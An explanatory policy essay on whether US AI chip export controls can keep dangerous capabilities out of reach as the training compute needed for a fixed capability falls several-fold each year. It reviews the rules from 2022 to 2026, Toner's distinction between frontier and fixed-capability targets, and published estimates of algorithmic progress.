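# Falling compute costs and whether chip controls can keep dangerous AI capabilities out of reach

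## What is the difference between slowing a rival and denying a capability?

Export controls on AI chips let a government decide which foreign buyers may have the processors used to build and run AI. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022. The controls limit compute, the computing operations that go into training or running an AI model, and a developer without enough chips cannot train the most capable models. But the compute needed to match any earlier level of performance falls several-fold each year. A country or group that cannot build this year's best model may be able to build its equal a few years later, with ordinary hardware that would not draw attention at customs. How much that matters depends on the purpose of the controls, and people have had at least two in mind: slowing a rival and denying a dangerous capability.

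Researchers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The H200, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ of them per second. Ten thousand H200s running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they averaged 40 per cent of their top speed, an ordinary figure for a large training run. With half as many chips, the same total takes twice as long, so a limit on chips also limits how much compute a developer can use to train a model in a given time.

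That arithmetic applies to training, the process that creates a model by adjusting its parameters, which are often billions of numbers. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. A single answer costs a tiny fraction of what the training run cost, although a company with millions of users can spend heavily on inference too. Anyone who obtains a finished model pays only for inference, not for training. Some developers publish their models' parameters, also known as weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models and modify them, including in ways the developer would not allow. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor what users ask for and cut them off.

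The frontier is the most capable models that exist at a given time, so it moves as models improve. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as carrying out a given kind of cyberattack unaided, that stays the same as the frontier advances. When the worry is misuse, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with what that person could do without it. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found gives little uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

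### The controls in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption of denial for the strongest. It also restricts the machines that make such chips. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau has judged applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case. Few of these chips are now being shipped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping without explaining why. Beijing was also holding back imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000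 each. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends the controls to rented chips. Chinese companies could previously rent chips abroad that they were barred from buying because, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009 that selling computing time is not an export. The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that chips sent there would be diverted to China. Nobody has publicly established how many chips smugglers have already moved. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire (2026) expected Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year, one of which would restrict sales of Nvidia's newer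 Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

One reason to control chips is to keep a rival's best models behind one's own. Another is to keep a specific dangerous capability, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, away from states, criminals or terrorists who would use it. People often treat these aims as one, and while a capability is new the same control can serve both, because only the best models have that capability and only the largest clusters of chips can produce those models.

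Over time, a chip control can keep slowing a rival yet fail to deny it a dangerous capability, because the two aims have different tests of success. The control slows the rival as long as the rival's models trail by more than they otherwise would have, even if they improve every year. It fails to deny a capability once the rival attains it, however far ahead the leading laboratories are by then. If a control permanently holds a country to a tenth of the leader's compute, for example, the country may never catch up at the frontier, but it can train a model equal to any past one as soon as the compute required for that model has fallen tenfold.

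The names for this distinction come from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board. She was answering a proposal to prevent catastrophic misuse by restricting access to dangerous models indefinitely. Her argument starts from the fact that the cost of training the very best model keeps rising, while the cost of reproducing any particular level of performance drops quickly once somebody has reached it. A policy with a frontier target, meaning the most advanced systems of the day, can therefore concentrate on a small number of enormous, expensive projects. A policy with a fixed-capability target gets harder to enforce from the day the capability appears, because reproducing it keeps getting cheaper. Toner's examples of such a capability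 are guiding a beginner through an attack on the American power grid or through making smallpox at home.

Toner explains the problem by imagining that a small nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, inspectors could track large quantities of uranium and watch the few advanced enrichment plants, as they do now. As the requirements fell, they would have to watch smaller stocks and cruder plants. Eventually they would have to scrutinize anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become both more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology has not changed this way, which is part of why nonproliferation has been workable. Toner thinks AI is changing this way, and quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done only a couple of years later on a laptop with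 a high-end gaming chip.

AI is harder to control than the comparison with uranium suggests, because every bomb needs its own uranium, whereas a trained model can be copied at almost no cost. If one developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to train it. However, a copy is useless without hardware to run it, and a large model can need a lot of hardware. Toner's figure of a couple of years is also a rough generalisation, which may well be right for typical AI tasks and wrong for some dangerous ones.

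Because of this distinction, she judges chip controls "useless" for stopping anyone from stacking eight graphics processors (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip) in a basement, but "much more realistic" for reducing the number of players who can build the clusters that frontier training currently demands. Those clusters may hold hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips. Part of the reason is that large purchases are easier to spot. An order of that size involves a handful of possible suppliers, billions of dollars and a building with the electricity supply of a town, while a small business might buy eight chips.

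Some people reply that the frontier is what matters even for misuse, because whoever has the best models can use them to defend against weaker ones. On that view, slowing rivals would protect against attackers without denying them any capability, because a defender with next year's model could find and fix the holes that this year's model can exploit. Toner grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. She treats it as one use of what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. That seems right, since a lead in models protects only those who have put the better models to work, and a water company that hasn't updated its software gets no protection from a better model in a San Francisco lab.

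### What governments have said the controls are for

The first of the rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect on 7 October 2022. The bureau's reasons concerned the Chinese state, which it said was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions and planning, improve autonomous military systems such as those for electronic warfare, refine calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. The bureau also noted China's stated goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It wanted to "limit the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips or further develop AI" for uses contrary to American interests.

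China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so no chip rule could deny it the ability to make one. Although some of these reasons sound like denial of specific abilities, especially nuclear weapons design, the bureau could hope only to slow the improvement of China's existing arsenal. None of the reasons concerns criminals or terrorists with a capable model. The phrase about further developing AI comes closest to a frontier target, but it is tied to military and surveillance uses.

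A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put more emphasis on AI models. In its introduction, the bureau described the controls as critical for "preventing or limiting" further development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. It added that advanced AI models, trained on advanced chips, can improve the design and use of all of these, and that China sought such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The bureau did not say whether it aimed to prevent these developments or only limit them, and its concern about being surpassed was about relative position.

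The AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other rule to stating a denial aim outright, but it never really operated. The bureau issued it in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, as a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that also covered the weights of certain models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes its purpose as keeping advanced AI "out of the hands of malicious actors" while giving trustworthy buyers access to the best models and the chip clusters to train them. "Malicious actors" is a much wider class than one rival government. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including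 the classification for model weights.

The policy since then fits a frontier target much better. When the Bureau of Industry and Security eased restrictions on H200 sales to China in January 2026, it said its purpose was to maintain American technological superiority and the benefits of US leadership in AI. The conditions it attached mostly compare the two countries. For instance, an exporter must certify that total shipments of a chip to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received, and that no American order will be delayed as a result. Such conditions can preserve a lead in computing power, but they have almost no bearing on whether someone in China can reach a given level of hacking ability, because that depends on how many chips the person has, regardless of the American supply.

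The November 2026 rule on rented chips has a vaguer stated purpose. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials spoke of preventing circumvention of existing restrictions and keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security. Morrison Foerster explain that the new licence requirement applies when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H200s. That threshold is sensible if the aim is to stop a Chinese company from training frontier models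 in Malaysia, but someone who needs to rent only eight chips, or even eighty, falls far below it.

Toner told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that there had been "very little agreement on what the goal of these export controls is". She thought the early case about military uses and human rights abuses fit the policy poorly, because drones carry small chips rather than data-centre processors, and image or speech recognition for surveillance doesn't need a giant cluster. Officials then shifted to China's ability to build very advanced AI systems, the rationale she thought made sense. Later David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as American market share in chips, which meant that a sale to China counted as a success rather than a leak. The shifts were a little less clean than Toner describes, since the 2022 text already mentioned AI development. But she is right that these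 goals recommend different policies, and that nobody can tell whether the controls are working without choosing one.

This leaves open whether chip controls can deny a capability for a while, whatever their drafters intended. Toner's basement is the extreme case. A government that wants a hacking model may have ten thousand chips and good engineers, while a criminal group may have a rented server and somebody else's open-weight model. A capability that takes an enormous cluster today could stay out of reach of both for months or years. Toner's distinction explains why that delay ends, but not how long a chip control can keep a fixed capability from an actor who wants it.

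## Why does the same capability get cheaper to reach?

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. By 2021 it cost $5, a 223-fold fall according to InfoQ's (2022) summary of that year's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Language models have also become cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses cases like these to motivate a simple model of why the cost falls and who gains from it.

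### How the model works

An actor spends i dollars on training, and hardware turns the money into b computing operations, so b = f_h(i). Algorithms then turn the operations into performance, so p = f_a(b). Put together:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word of text it hasn't seen. Over time, new chips provide more operations for the same money, and new algorithms achieve better performance with the same number of operations.

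An actor who spends the same amount next year will get more performance, because the money will buy more operations and each operation will do more. This is the performance effect. Since performance rises smoothly with spending, a smaller budget will then be enough to reach this year's performance. This is the access effect. On a graph of performance against spending, both effects are the same shift of the curve, seen either as a move upward (more performance for the same money) or as a move leftward (the same performance for less money).

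*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already derived both effects for training data rather than compute. One of its examples is the deepfake, a faked video of a real person. Deepfakes would be much less disruptive if making one required thousands of hours of footage, but one system needed as few as 32 frames.

To see how the two effects fit together, suppose efficiency improves tenfold. A company that spends $100 million can now match the model that a larger company used to get for $1 billion. But if the larger company still spends $1 billion, it now gets a model that would have cost $10 billion before.

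Tucker and colleagues also consider improvements that work like giving everyone the same fixed amount of extra data, rather than multiplying what each person already has. Reusing data from another task is one example. Such improvements help someone with little data a lot but barely help someone with plenty, so they narrow the gap. Pilz and colleagues' model allows for either kind of improvement because it assumes only that the same money buys more performance each year.

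### Three actors and Capability X

Pilz and colleagues connect performance to capabilities a government would worry about by supposing that a model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold. They then follow three kinds of actor. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI into its products, has a moderate budget and isn't trying to advance the frontier. An individual or small academic group can afford very little.

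At first, nobody's budget is enough to reach Capability X. Efficiency improves, and the large investor reaches it. After another round of improvement, the secondary actor reaches it too, with the same budget as before, and after a third round so does the individual. In Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the large investor has already reached a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the secondary actor reaches X.

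The order of the three never changes, which is enough for a frontier target, but by the third round all of them have X.

The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from improvements in efficiency, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true, and the differences from reality can help either the leader or the followers. It is reasonable to expect the biggest spender to reach a new capability first with general-purpose models, but not always with specialised ones. AlphaFold, an advanced protein-structure predictor, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so a specialised biological tool with a dangerous use could first appear in a fairly modest laboratory.

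### Why a rival doesn't need better chips

Chip controls limit b, the number of operations a rival can perform. Even if they worked perfectly and b never rose again, the rival would lose only the gains that come through f_h. f_a would keep improving, so the same b would yield better performance each year, and reaching any given level of performance would take fewer operations. The access effect can therefore occur even if the rival never gets more or better chips.

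The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes close to isolating this. Entrants train a small language model to a set level of prediction accuracy as fast as they can, always on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, classified all 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Nearly all of the speed-up came from needing fewer operations. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* attributes a factor of only about 1.1 to everything else, such as keeping the chips busier.

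METR also examined where the techniques came from. Those that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, those they adapted from earlier work a further threefold, and those they invented 1.6-fold. These factors multiply, so a newcomer who read widely could have achieved most of the gain without original research. Techniques from the speedrun can also spread abroad without any shipment of chips. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that first appeared in the speedrun, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

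The contest is a poor guide to how fast costs fall for dangerous models. Its model has about 124 million parameters, and METR warns that what works at that size may not matter for models a thousand times larger.

A more serious objection is that discovering better methods takes chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose V3 model made headlines for its low cost, is an example. Gregory Allen testified to the House science committee that V3's final training run used 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, worth about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That is about two months on 2,000 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just outside the October 2022 rules. The $5.6 million leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, write that DeepSeek had run a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, and reportedly had another of 50,000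 H800s. They think these clusters were probably crucial to finding DeepSeek's efficient methods by trial and error.

Tight controls could therefore slow both a rival's own discoveries and f_a. They do much less to stop the rival from using discoveries that others have published. Heim and Huang see V3 as an ordinary case of both effects. The efficiency that let DeepSeek reach a given level with 2,000 chips, they argue, will probably let a company with 200,000 newer chips build a considerably stronger model.

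### Where the savings come from

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a good recent example because people have kept retraining it. The original took 32 of Google's TPU chips a week and cost about $43,000. In January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy beat its score on a set of 22 tests with a three-hour run on eight rented H100s, for $73. He wrote in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that the gains came from hardware, software, algorithms and data. By 9 March the run took 1.80 hours, according to the *Leaderboard* that tracks later attempts with nanochat, his code for the project. At the same rental price that is about $43, a thousandth of the original cost. All of the improvements in that last record came from an AI system doing research on its own. The model is not dangerous. In the notes to *nanochat*, Karpathy compares talking to it with talking to a kindergartener.

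It is hard to say how much of the fall came from each source. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), divides the 600-fold drop to $73 into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8× from better data. He offers this as a plausibility check and says he has no experience of training such models. If he is about right, someone limited to 2019 chips could still have cut the cost at least fortyfold through better algorithms and data. Gundlach's estimate, which stops in 2024, is much less favourable to a rival without new chips. He attributes a factor of ten to lower hardware prices, three to fewer operations, and a little over two to everything else, but warns that some of his inputs could be off by a factor of four. His estimate does not cover the later speedrun gains, which came mostly from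 using fewer operations.

The most familiar reason is that chips deliver more performance per dollar. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the performance per dollar of processors used in machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, compares Nvidia's 2016 P100 with its recent GB300. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Some of the gain in AI chips comes from specialisation. They can do arithmetic with less precise numbers, which is faster and good enough for training. Better chips are the only source of falling costs that chip controls block directly.

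Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. A developer might change how the parts of a network connect, how its parameters are adjusted after each batch of examples, or how large those adjustments are at each stage of training. Most such changes reduce compute only a little, but the reductions add up. Between 2012 and 2019, they cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, by a factor of about 44, not counting any improvement in chips.

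Data has probably mattered more than the attention it gets suggests. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer public datasets draw on far more of the web, and some of their makers train a separate model to pick out the text most likely to help. When nanochat switched to such a dataset in March 2026, the record time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02 on the same chips, although three of the seven runs behind the new figure scored slightly below GPT-2. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using a typical one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

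Those models were tiny, and the researchers suspect that careful selection matters less for large ones, which can absorb more mediocre text. They also think newer recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a test on small models would miss. Gundlach argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset about ten times, so much of the apparent gain from better data since then may come from using more fresh text with less repetition. He estimates the gain from quality alone at two- to fourfold. The dispute matters less for chip controls than for the history of the field, because a rival can download a public dataset as easily as public code.

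A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The stronger model's answers serve as worked examples, so the new model gets some of the benefit of a training run that somebody else paid for. Byrnes counts distillation among the data improvements with important effects and thinks it largely explains why small, cheap models keep getting better. In the three-actor example, each actor depends on its own training, but distillation breaks that rule. It favours followers, because the developer of the best model has no stronger one to learn from.

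### What narrows or widens the lead

The leader's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has barely improved them since. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Smaller actors catch up because the access effect continues to bring capabilities below the ceiling within their reach. Some dangerous capabilities may have such a ceiling. If a model can already give a beginner complete and correct instructions for doing something terrible, a better model can add little, and the leader's next model may not help much in defending against it either.

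When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, and nobody can undo such a release. Stealing weights also avoids the expense of training, and the thief might be a competitor, a government or a major terrorist group.

In the model, rising investment widens the gap at X only by letting the leader get there sooner. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, against GPT-3's $4.6 million three years earlier, and Epoch AI (2026) put the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The leader gains from both higher spending and efficiency, while a follower with a flat budget improves only through efficiency. The follower's date depends on its own budget and on efficiency, so the leader's extra spending does not delay it. That spending may even bring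 the date forward, if some of it goes into research that others can copy.

Some improvements also raise efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91 per cent of the efficiency gains at a scale of 2 × 10²³ FLOP to two such changes, the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against the amount of data. These improvements widen the gap between a leading laboratory and an individual, but they give less protection against a government or large company that can afford a training run of the same size.

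Unlike a leader's larger budget, its secret methods hold followers back, because they leave followers with a worse f_a. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has estimated that because of such a handicap his company needed twice the compute to get the same results, and twice that again because it learned less from its data, for a total of four times as much. Followers can still close a gap like that without new chips, by working out the methods themselves or hiring people who already know them.

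## How fast does the training compute for a fixed capability fall?

Estimates of how fast the training compute for a given capability falls range from less than twofold a year to about sixtyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, gives a range of two- to sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives three- to sixtyfold. After three years, a twofold yearly fall leaves an eighth of the original requirement, while a sixtyfold fall leaves less than a two-hundred-thousandth. The rate matters for rules that apply only to training runs above a certain size. *The Closing Window* explains that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually someone might train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor, or even on one consumer graphics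 chip.

All these figures measure software progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for the same capability as algorithms and data improve. Many papers call it algorithmic progress. At 3× a year, a capability that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today takes 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. This rate excludes the further savings from cheaper chips.

### Two ways of measuring

Nearly all estimates come from records of how much compute released models took to train, how well they scored on tests and when they came out.

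The simpler method is to choose a score and find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On a graph of training compute (log scale) against release date, these models form a descending line whose slope is the rate of progress. Anson Ho, who has worked on several of the main estimates, calls this method "lines on a graph" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 guide for Epoch AI.

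This method assumes little about how compute and capability are related, but it needs good data. Most lines include only a handful of models, so one unusual model can badly distort the slope. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month apart in 2025 and performed similarly, but GPT-5 took about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month for a year would be a fall of 5¹², or 244 million-fold. Ho doubts that the difference reflects real software progress. More likely, xAI used more compute than it needed.

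The second method fits one equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F like this:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability C rises as compute grows, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

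Estimating k required models that shared a training recipe and differed only in size, so that compute alone explained the differences in capability. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The central estimate is therefore that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold each year.

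That figure depends heavily on k, which was estimated from 12 models. Using k from Llama 2 gives 4× a year, and using k from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. If extra compute does less to improve a model, more of the observed improvement must be attributed to software. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1× to 50× a year. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs from the others. They trust it less but had no strong reason to leave it out.

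The equation also uses a single k for every year and every size of run, so it assumes that better software saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. This assumption went untested for lack of data, and it may well be wrong.

### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study, also led by Ho, that applied the second method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall of 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×, with an interval of roughly 1.8× to 6.3×. Epoch AI says that with updated data the interval widens to between 1.5× and 64×.

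The study covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. It also assumes, falsely, that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. The laboratories with the most compute tend to have good methods too, so it is hard to tell statistically which of the two produced a high score. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction. Ho accepts that the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his study found, and calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

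*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much higher figures. It is a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Scher distinguishes two kinds of algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is how much less training compute later models need to match a level that others reached before. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve because of better software, for a given growth in compute. Frontier progress is hard to observe because it depends on how an enormous training run with old methods would have turned out. Catch-up progress is easier to measure, and it is the kind that matters for keeping a capability out of reach.

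Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index that averages ten benchmarks, and drew a line through the models that used the least training compute at each level. The lines showed compute falling by about 2× to about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. An average that gave more weight to the lines he trusted was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Some of the lines begin with models that have a reputation for using a lot of compute for what they can do, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When he removed those two, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. His overall estimate is lower, at 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×.

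Two of Alibaba's models illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. But it costs more to run because it writes long chains of reasoning before it answers.

Much of the gap between published estimates of 3× and 60× a year comes from whether a study follows typical models or those that need the least compute. A single dataset can produce almost the whole range. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For the average model, improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. The least compute any model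 needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold by the end of the period among ten major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The period is a little over two years at most, so these falls come to at least 6× and 60× a year.

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI guide is that the training compute for a fixed capability falls about 10× a year once all training is counted, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. He stresses that this is a judgement and might shift from day to day. He believes in a fall of several-fold a year mainly because different methods all allow it, though none has good enough data to be convincing alone. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From how MMLU scores rise with compute, he estimates a gain of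 2× to 5× a year.

More recent work has not narrowed the range much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 3× a year for pre-training alone, and both 3.5× and Ho's 10× for training as a whole. Tadepalli pools four estimates into about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×, but he gives the most weight to the cost of running models because he is asking how fast AI could accelerate its own research. He found that the sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

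One recent result is hard to reconcile with any fast rate of decline. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best score that developers could get from a given amount of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models still predicted the best scores of newer ones, with an error below 2 per cent. The best attainable score kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. If compute requirements had fallen tenfold a year for every capability, the newer models should have beaten the old curves easily. The old curves may have held partly because scores flatten out near the top of a test, where even a large improvement hardly shows. But the result is still a reason to doubt that one rate fits all capabilities.

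### Gains that grow with the size of the run

If compute efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have used compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data explains much of the gain, drawing on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge also saw signs that algorithms had begun to matter more in 2025, however, partly because training by trial and error had started to work on language models. The other likely explanation is scale-dependent progress, meaning improvements that save a larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones.

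In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than half. The separate savings multiplied to 21.7×, but a model with all the changes needed only 7.9 times less compute because the changes' effects partly overlap. The researchers then included estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. This brought the total to about 76×, almost 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

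Next, they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew as the runs got bigger. To reach one level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, the trend gives an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data contributes another 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the Transformer and the 2022 correction make up 88 per cent of it. (The paper's first version put their share at 91 per cent, for a larger run.)

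Most of this gain disappears in small training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware over ten years. They conclude that big developers have gained much more from new algorithms than small ones.

The weak part of the argument is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. Ho calls the first version "heroically extrapolating" because its experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP (10¹⁷ for the LSTMs), but its conclusions concerned runs of 10²³. The revised version's extrapolation stops about a factor of ten lower, which helps a little. But a small error in how steeply the LSTM improves with size still becomes a large one over several orders of magnitude, and few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well. Tadepalli reports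 a total of 6,930× using the paper's results, about twice the revised figure.

Ho thinks the paper is good evidence that scale matters but does not settle how much. The paper's rate is well below his 10×. It also takes its figure for data from other studies and leaves out post-training. Ho notes that models improved a lot in the year before he wrote, even though training compute hardly grew. Better data explains that more easily than scale does.

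Steven Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He imagines that developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger at 2025 sizes than at 2018 sizes, Ho's 2024 method would show a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, even though nobody had improved the algorithms. Byrnes therefore considers the halving every eight months "mostly a weird artifact" of the method. He estimates that improvements in learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, total less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. This estimate excludes software progress from data and distillation, which he counts separately.

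His example seems logically right, and it means that every rate depends on a starting point. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that gains about 63 per cent a year in efficiency when measured against the LSTM. The yearly gain is zero when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, because the advantage over it stays at 2×.

Newer experiments on small models also show slow progress, even with better data included. Dwarkesh Podcast's comparison of recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. The newest recipe and dataset together needed about 15 times less compute than the oldest, a reduction of 1.57× a year. The researchers attribute the low figure to the small size of the runs and to what they left out, including synthetic data, expert-written data and most of the techniques that matter only for long texts.

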